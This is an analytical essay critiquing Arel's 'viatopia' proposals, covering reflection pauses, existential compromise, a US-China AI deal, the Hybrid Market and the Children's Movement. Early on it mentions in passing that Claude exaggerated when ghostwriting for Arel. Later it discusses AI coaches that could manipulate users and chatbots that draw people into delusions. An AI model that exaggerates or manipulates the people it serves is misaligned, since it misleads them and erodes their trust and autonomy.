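Arel's "instrumental commoditization thesis" is that advanced AI will make almost any clearly specified plan easy to carry out. Whether we can carry out a plan would then matter less than whether we should. Arel also relies on Beckstead's point that people with the right values can work out how to achieve them, while people with the wrong values may go further down the wrong path until they no longer want to turn back.

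The thesis fits software and mathematics well in 2026. AI systems do a lot of skilled work in both, and a test or a proof checker can often confirm the result. There is usually no such test for whether a project was worth doing. Claude exaggerated when ghostwriting for Arel, which is a small example, but this was one person's use of a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about how well AI can set priorities now.

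The thesis fits institutions less well, and institutions are what Arel most wants to design. An AI system could draft a constitution in minutes, but putting it into effect requires governments and the public to consent and then keep cooperating. Arel thinks winning over decision-makers may be the biggest challenge for reflection. If so, carrying out the plan would still be a bottleneck.

The thesis is also in tension with automated macrostrategy. Arel expects sufficiently advanced AI to produce better strategy than humans can. If it does, much of the work of choosing a direction will become easy too. If it doesn't, direction will stay scarce, but automated research won't provide the reliable judgement that Arel's reply to Shulman needs. Arel responds that people may not want to hand decisions about values over to AI, even if they could. This is reasonable, but it means the bottleneck depends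 partly on whether people choose to keep control, and some people would choose not to.

Finally, Arel argues that leaders under pressure may take a proposal that is already available rather than search through every possibility. Few people are now trying to shape what society does with advanced AI, so a well-prepared idea could have unusual influence. But cheap AI labour weakens this argument too. If leaders can get a detailed alternative overnight, having written one years earlier is less of an advantage. Years of criticism, small trials and public trust are harder to produce quickly, so they are probably the most useful things to prepare. Leaders might also pick whichever design keeps them in power, even if better ones are available.

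### Buying time to choose

In the Forethought piece on bootstrapping, MacAskill suggests that people could get a long period of reflection by starting with a short one. Once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country would invite representatives from every country to a one-month constitutional convention to decide questions such as how to allocate resources in space and what rights AI systems should have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people wanted to do all the reflecting themselves.

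MacAskill applies the same idea to a pause in frontier AI development. A one-month pause is much easier to accept than one lasting several decades, and the leading country might be able to pause alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders would have better information and AI advice than anyone has today, and they could decide they needed another month.

Arel emphasises that reflection uncovers new questions. Delegates writing a constitution might realise that they had not properly considered the moral status of digital minds, and so have a good reason to extend the convention. That seems plausible, but a country with a six-month lead can take only about six one-month pauses before a rival that keeps working catches up, and any further pause needs the rival's agreement.

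Bootstrapping also requires someone to want the first pause, which Arel's "diversity mechanism" is meant to encourage. If only one detailed design for viatopia exists when people become able to build it, leaders may just use that one, but if there are dozens of attractive designs, it will be obvious that leaders should stop and compare them.

Having many designs to choose from could also produce deadlock. Suppose three equal blocs are choosing between designs A, B and C. One bloc ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two blocs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever design wins, a majority would rather have a different one.

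Deadlock might not be bad if everyone kept talking and nobody could act alone, since it would amount to a pause. But if blocs could act alone, a bloc that expected to lose the comparison would have a reason to implement its own design first. The others would then have a reason to hurry, and finished designs would make hurrying easier for all of them. Arel gives no historical example of many options leading to either patience or a race. The result probably depends on whether the parties have already agreed not to act alone. The diversity mechanism gives them a reason to agree but no way to enforce the agreement.

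MacAskill's temporary constitution could make a race less likely, because a bloc that lost one round could reopen the question a year later. Trying several designs side by side would also lower the stakes. Neither would help much with irreversible decisions, such as sending ships to claim distant galaxies, so the parties would need to agree on those before they began comparing designs.

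## How society might reach viatopia and stay on course

Deep Reflection works only if people hold off on irreversible changes until it is finished and then act on its conclusions. Arel calls the first condition feasibility and the second actionability.

Arel hopes that viatopia would meet both conditions. Arel thinks most people are "satisficers", content once they have enough. If AI made them much better off, they might accept limits on its most dangerous uses, especially if medicine and education still advanced quickly. They would also grow wiser over time, so they would want to follow the strategy eventually recommended through Deep Reflection.

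Satisfied people may be happy to wait, but they have little reason to act on a demanding conclusion afterwards. Whether they act therefore depends on whether their values change while they wait.

### Safety, then abundance, then the long term

Arel wants protection from extinction and power grabs before viatopia begins. Once it begins, society would first meet everyone's basic needs, such as food, shelter and financial security, and soon afterwards improve health and greatly extend lives. AI and robots would supply most of the labour. People could then turn to harder problems, including violence, education, relationships and the search for meaning. Arel expects that as people made progress on these, more of them would start to care about humanity's ultimate fate. The sequence applies the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs to the whole world, and Arel calls it a very basic toy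 model that is probably wrong in some respects.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. According to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, some earlier elites who no longer had to worry about necessities supported art, science and public institutions, while others drifted into boredom, status games and domination. The culture and institutions around them influenced which way they went. Abundance may allow people to care about the long term, but Arel needs some further mechanism to make that likely.

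Timing is also a problem. Arel suggests that AI safety advocates could move on to Deep Reflection once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But Arel also thinks a powerful group could lock in its values before then. As a partial answer, Arel proposes training advocates in advance, since the opportunity to shape policy may be brief.

### AI companies as allies

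Arel wants AI companies to tell policymakers that reflection should be a main use of advanced AI, and to show them previews of both alarming and beneficial systems. Companies could also explain viatopia to the public, help research how to design it, and agree among themselves to build the most useful applications early.

Arel expects this help mostly because of what company leaders have said. Many signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement that advanced AI should be safe and its benefits widely shared, and several have described futures without disease or scarcity. Arel also cites the effective altruists on Anthropic's staff and on the trust that helps oversee the company. Arel concedes that some of this may be "safety washing", or talk that makes a company look responsible, and that competition may push companies away from goals they sincerely hold. Even so, Arel thinks they might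 return to those goals once they have aligned advanced AI.

The companies' conduct in 2026 gives this some support. In September, Google DeepMind's institute published *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay by the Cambridge academic Stephen Cave. Cave (2026) argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that society must decide which transformations it wants from AI. That is close to the starting point of viatopia, and publishing it is the kind of public communication Arel asked for. But publishing an essay takes a company little effort, and Cave does not run the company's research.

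Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement is too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, so humanists should lead instead. Arel sees effective altruists inside Anthropic as a way to influence the company, but the company can also influence the movement. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing makes this worry more serious, because anyone in the movement who owns shares will benefit if the company grows.

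Arel's case for automated macrostrategy assumes that AI companies, left alone, will use their best models to build better AI rather than to study where society should go. That is also a reason not to treat them as natural allies. They will probably help where helping is cheap or profitable, as with AI tutors and medical tools. Arel has less reason to count on them for things that would make them lose their lead, such as large donations of computing power.

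This affects who should design viatopia. In October 2025, MacAskill suggested in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that effective altruists could contribute to a "second Enlightenment". They would help work out a social, cultural and institutional framework for the age of AGI (AI that can do most of what people can), as Enlightenment thinkers did for the modern era. Arel used a similar phrase in the title of a post on 11 September 2026, *Questions for the "New Enlightenment" in the Age of AGI*. If Williams is right, effective altruists are badly placed to lead such a movement. The original Enlightenment had many rival schools and nobody in charge, which is probably a better model for viatopia.

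### Governments and the public

Arel gives priority to the US government, because most leading AI development happens in the United States and elected officials have to listen to voters. The government could pay for viatopian applications that have no market yet, negotiate treaties, and work with companies to test proposals before expanding them. Arel would most like to see a laboratory devoted to viatopia, perhaps run internationally, similar to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that invented the transistor. International agreement matters because a country that restrained itself alone might fall behind the others. AI could search huge numbers of possible treaties for one that every party would accept.

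Members of the public could ask for these policies, vote for them, start companies or run for office. Arel thinks advocates can promise them a future that keeps getting better, without mentioning the deep future or "weird sci-fi possibilities".

This makes it easier to win support for viatopia, but it weakens the consent Arel wants. Someone might vote for abundance and safety without knowing that the designers also hoped to change voters' values and keep everyone near the Sun for centuries. Opponents would find this out, since Arel's essays are public. Stating the long-term aim plainly and letting people support the near-term benefits for their own reasons would be more honest, and probably safer politically.

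### Existential compromise

Some people may never want Deep Reflection. Arel's answer is existential compromise, a bargain in which people with very different values can each get most of what they want because future resources are so large.

The idea comes from an example by Bostrom and Shulman, who imagine "super-beneficiaries", beings with unusually strong moral claims because they turn resources into wellbeing so efficiently. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would ideally give these beings everything, while most humans would prefer to keep everything. If the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, the total utilitarian gets 99.99% of the value of their ideal outcome. The humans may still get 90% or more of the value of theirs, because 0.01% of the resources in space is far more than they know how to use.

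Arel uses a figure of 10⁵² or more human lives for what the far future could hold, so 0.01% of that would be enough for 10⁴⁸ lives. Arel suggests elsewhere that "trillions of trillions of trillions" of lifetimes, or about 10³⁶, would satisfy everyone who wanted a modest utopia, which is only one part in 10¹⁶ of the total.

The bargain works so well because one side gains little from additional resources after a certain point. If two groups each want as much as possible of incompatible things, splitting the resources equally leaves each with half of what it wanted. Compromise also fails if people care about what happens in someone else's share. Giving humans their own galaxy will not comfort a person who believes that conscious AI systems are suffering in a distant one. And a group could demand a larger share by threatening to create something the others hate.

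In MacAskill's related idea of a "grand bargain", people with different values trade to their mutual benefit. *Better Futures* discusses trade and compromise for the case where only some people aim at the good. Bargaining is therefore a fallback for when people do not come to share the same values, and Arel needs it for the same reason.

The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a more realistic pair of parties. Both want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people with a "humanity forever" view want the future to stay recognisably human, while others want radically different successors to take over. Dividing space between them might satisfy both groups if the first merely finds an AI-run future empty, but not if it regards any such future as a betrayal of humanity.

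### When one of the parties is a dictator

In August 2026 Arel posted a worry that applies directly to this kind of bargain. It was about Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China over advanced AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it the "positive vision" of the people behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Arel imagines that the two countries develop AGI together and that China may then do whatever it likes with a fraction of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population. A dictator could then have arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² people. If that is the total for all of space, China's share by population would be about a sixth of it, which is almost as alarming. Arel thinks such power would be wrong even if those people's lives were good on the whole.

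This is existential compromise with a government as one of the parties. The bargain satisfies the parties, but the people who will live in the dictator's share never agreed to it. A better version would give everyone the right to leave and forbid the worst treatment in every share, much as Arel's metatopia does for communities on a smaller scale. A dictator would have less reason to accept that version, though, and might prefer no deal.

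Arel is worried about what a government would do after the deal had succeeded. Supporters of Plan A have answered a different worry, about surveillance, and they may be right. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors argues that surveillance would be even more dangerous under the alternative plans. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that the plan's rules would mostly cover specialised chips, which can cost $40,000 each, and would barely affect the balance between freedom and oppression.

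*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more relevant objection. A real agreement should constrain the parties more than the balance of power already does, but Plan A might only give the United States and China a well-informed way to use brute force. If so, each government's share of space would depend on how strong it was in the year it signed. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI systems would be weak enforcers when the deal began and much stronger later. The agreement could therefore be hardest to reopen when people living under a dictatorship most needed it reopened.

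Arel does not reject such deals outright, because a dictator might use the share inefficiently, and the good done elsewhere would then far outweigh the harm. Arel asks for plans that avoid permanent dictatorship without being much more catastrophic in other ways, but does not yet have one.

### Who would stop the ships?

Arel's ban on leaving the solar system or galaxy before Deep Reflection is complete would be part of this compromise, but Arel does not say who would enforce it.

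The enforcer would have to notice every attempted departure and stop it early. If a ship left at 90% of the speed of light, a pursuer leaving a year later at 99% of the speed of light would take ten years to catch it. If both had the same top speed, the pursuer would never catch it. Keeping people inside the galaxy would be much harder than keeping them inside the solar system, because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across and a warning from the far side would take about 100,000 years to arrive.

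One country could try to enforce the rule alone, but it could also exempt itself. Having several rivals watch one another seems safer, as long as none thinks it could win a race to the stars. The author defending Plan A observes that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than whoever is ahead. In space, the country with the best ships would have the least reason to agree. A world authority could solve this, but it would need weapons and sensors throughout the solar system, and Arel has good reason to fear such an authority.

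The ban might also never end. Arel allows that the best form of reflection could be continuous, and so never "complete". A fixed term, renewable only by a new vote, would be easier to trust, but it would also give impatient groups a date to prepare for a launch.

### The Hybrid Market

The Hybrid Market is Arel's proposal for an economy that rewards people for all the good they do and charges them for all the harm. It would work roughly as follows:

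1. People and companies keep buying and selling as they do now.
2. An advanced AI system, using data from internet-connected devices, estimates the side effects of each transaction on everyone else, now and in the future.
3. Organisations receive a currency called "happies" for the total value they create and pay penalties for harm. Arel ties the currency to people's own reports of improved wellbeing, but also wants it to reward public goods such as lower existential risk.
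4. Owners continually pay rent on their assets, and the average return across the whole market is zero, so money moves toward those who are creating value. Arel compares this to a Harberger tax, under which owners state a price for what they own, pay tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it.
5. Humans decide through their investments which kinds of value matter most, and the AI predicts which projects will deliver them.

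For example, if a chemical sells for $10 and does $4 of damage to other people, the buyer pays $14. If a vaccine protects people who did not buy it, its maker earns extra. Economists have long recommended taxes and subsidies of this kind, and Arel extends them to every side effect, however far in the future it occurs.

That extension would make prices depend almost entirely on guesses that nobody could check. Suppose the AI estimates that the chemical has a one in 10³⁰ chance of causing extinction, which would prevent 10⁵² lives. The expected loss is 10²² lives, and no buyer could pay for it. If the AI instead estimated that the chemical reduced the risk by the same tiny amount, the maker would be owed an equally absurd reward. Arel's argument from complex cluelessness also implies that we don't know whether many of these effects are good or bad.

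Arel would therefore use proxies for long-term value, such as indices of institutional quality, and compares them to the standard measures in carbon markets. But institutional quality has no unit comparable to a tonne of gas, and companies would soon learn to raise their score without improving any institution. Arel calls the market decentralised, but somebody would have to run the AI, choose its data and collect the penalties, and that role would attract anyone planning a power grab.

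Arel argues for the Hybrid Market but offers no trial or formal model of it. The published description is one page long, though Arel had planned twelve. In it, Arel writes that the market probably requires AGI or very powerful forecasting AI. If it requires AGI, it could not help a society get through AGI's arrival.

### The Children's Movement

The Children's Movement would improve people's values by changing how they are raised. Governments and charities would train parents, teachers and childcare workers, pay childcare workers better, and extend parental leave. Children would have access to therapists and personal advocates, protection from abuse and neglect, and as much autonomy as suits their age. They would also learn to handle emotions, work together and think about whole systems. Arel expects them to become adults who reason carefully about values, support long-term priorities without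 coercion, and raise their own children the same way.

Arel wants to build on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child by adding more rights to things that children should receive. The treaty already includes some, such as rights to education and health care, so the proposal would extend its existing approach.

As evidence, Arel cites studies in which good early childhood programmes returned between $4 and $12 for every dollar spent, through later achievement and fewer bad outcomes. Arel admits that the studies are somewhat crude and measure near-term results. They are still a good reason to fund such programmes, but they don't show that the children grew up more willing to question their values or more concerned about people in the distant future.

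Arel wants children to reflect freely but also wants adults for whom longtermist projects "seem obvious and natural", and these aims conflict. If schools made longtermism feel obvious, its popularity would no longer be evidence that people had thought it through. A better test of the movement would be whether its graduates could argue well against longtermism, and whether some rejected it.

The movement is also slow. A child born in 2027 turns 18 in 2045, and Arel thinks AGI may arrive much sooner. Upbringing can therefore do little for the transition to advanced AI, though it can shape the long wait that follows a successful one.

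### Smaller projects

In the Good World Project, an AI interviewer would ask people what they value and help each of them describe a good future in writing. A wiki called Utopedia would break these visions into parts that others could recombine. The project would give far more people a say and supply the many designs that Arel's diversity mechanism needs. But Arel recognises that the interviewer could nudge millions of people toward the same answers.

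Arel uses "human-AI symbiosis" to mean tools that improve people's wisdom, wellbeing and agency as AI improves, so that humans can keep up well enough to continue making the important decisions. An AI coach, for example, would know a person's goals, habits and relationships, perhaps from wearable recorders, and help them act on their considered values. A coach with that much information would also be very good at manipulating people, and Arel says little about who would control it.

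On 1 April 2026 Arel jokingly announced the "Human-AI Symbiosis Movement", a self-declared cult in which AI systems hypnotise their users every day and a secret benchmark measures progress. Members who deny that it is a cult are unwelcome. Arel's joke for the same date in 2025 was "sEAd The Future", an "Effective Sperm and Egg Bank". The 2026 post makes fun of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots draw people into delusions, and it does not withdraw or extend the serious proposal. Still, the risk behind the joke is real, since a daily coach could shape someone's values without anyone calling it hypnosis.

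Crux is a forum for crucial considerations, which Arel said in October 2025 that Dony Christie was developing. Each user may post one idea a day, short enough to read in five minutes. Users rate the ideas, and those whose early ratings best predict the community's eventual view gain more voting power. This rewards people for spotting good ideas early, but penalises anyone who is right when the community stays wrong. Arel later wrote that software like this was now easy to build and that the main obstacle was getting people to use it, "something I struggled with" on Crux. Crux is a small but informative test of the instrumental commoditization thesis, because AI made the forum easy to build but people still had to want to use it.

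Arel is also designing a "flourishing futures fellowship", whose participants would develop projects on problems such as concentrated power. An October 2025 draft of a similar research programme describes narrowing 200 to 300 ideas down to two to four with detailed launch plans, over about 555 to 610 hours of work. Each idea would have to raise the chance of comprehensive reflection by a set percentage without increasing existential risk. Nobody yet knows how to measure that percentage, but the programme could still produce useful projects with narrower goals.

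### What could push society off course

Arel lists a dozen obstacles to viatopia, and several of them undermine the mechanisms above.

Status competition is a problem for abundance because only one person in a hundred can be in the top 1%, however rich a society becomes. It is also a problem for existential compromise, because humans with 0.01% of all resources might have everything they could use and still resent the beings with the other 99.99%. Separate communities with their own ways of earning respect might help, as long as their members did not keep comparing themselves with outsiders.

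Arel also worries about groups that seek power for some goal other than Deep Reflection, and about groups that have more children. A group that starts with 1% of the population and grows by 2% a year would equal the rest of the population in about 230 years if everyone else's numbers stayed the same. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked more generally whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that maximise replication and resource consumption.

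Fixed shares of resources would help, because a group that grew faster would have to spread its share more thinly. Shares based on population, like the one Arel imagines for China, would reward faster growth unless everyone agreed to use a census date in the past. Fixed shares also need an enforcer that a larger and more aggressive group cannot overpower. Cooperative groups could pool their strength to enforce the shares, but they would have to do so before the rival grew too large.

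Impatience and stagnation call for opposite remedies. Impatient people may want to settle space or adopt new technology long before reflection has finished, so viatopia needs ways to hold them back. But a ruling group, or a worldwide democratic majority, could use the same powers to freeze society's values. Longer lives might make this worse by keeping people with fixed opinions around. Temporary restrictions are therefore safer than permanent ones, even though impatient people can more easily wait them out.

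Arel thinks these problems are probably solvable, because advanced AI could help design and govern viatopia. AI might well find better treaties and institutions than humans have. But the groups that want to stop viatopia will also have advanced AI, and a group that only wants to grow or win will have a much simpler problem for its AI to solve.
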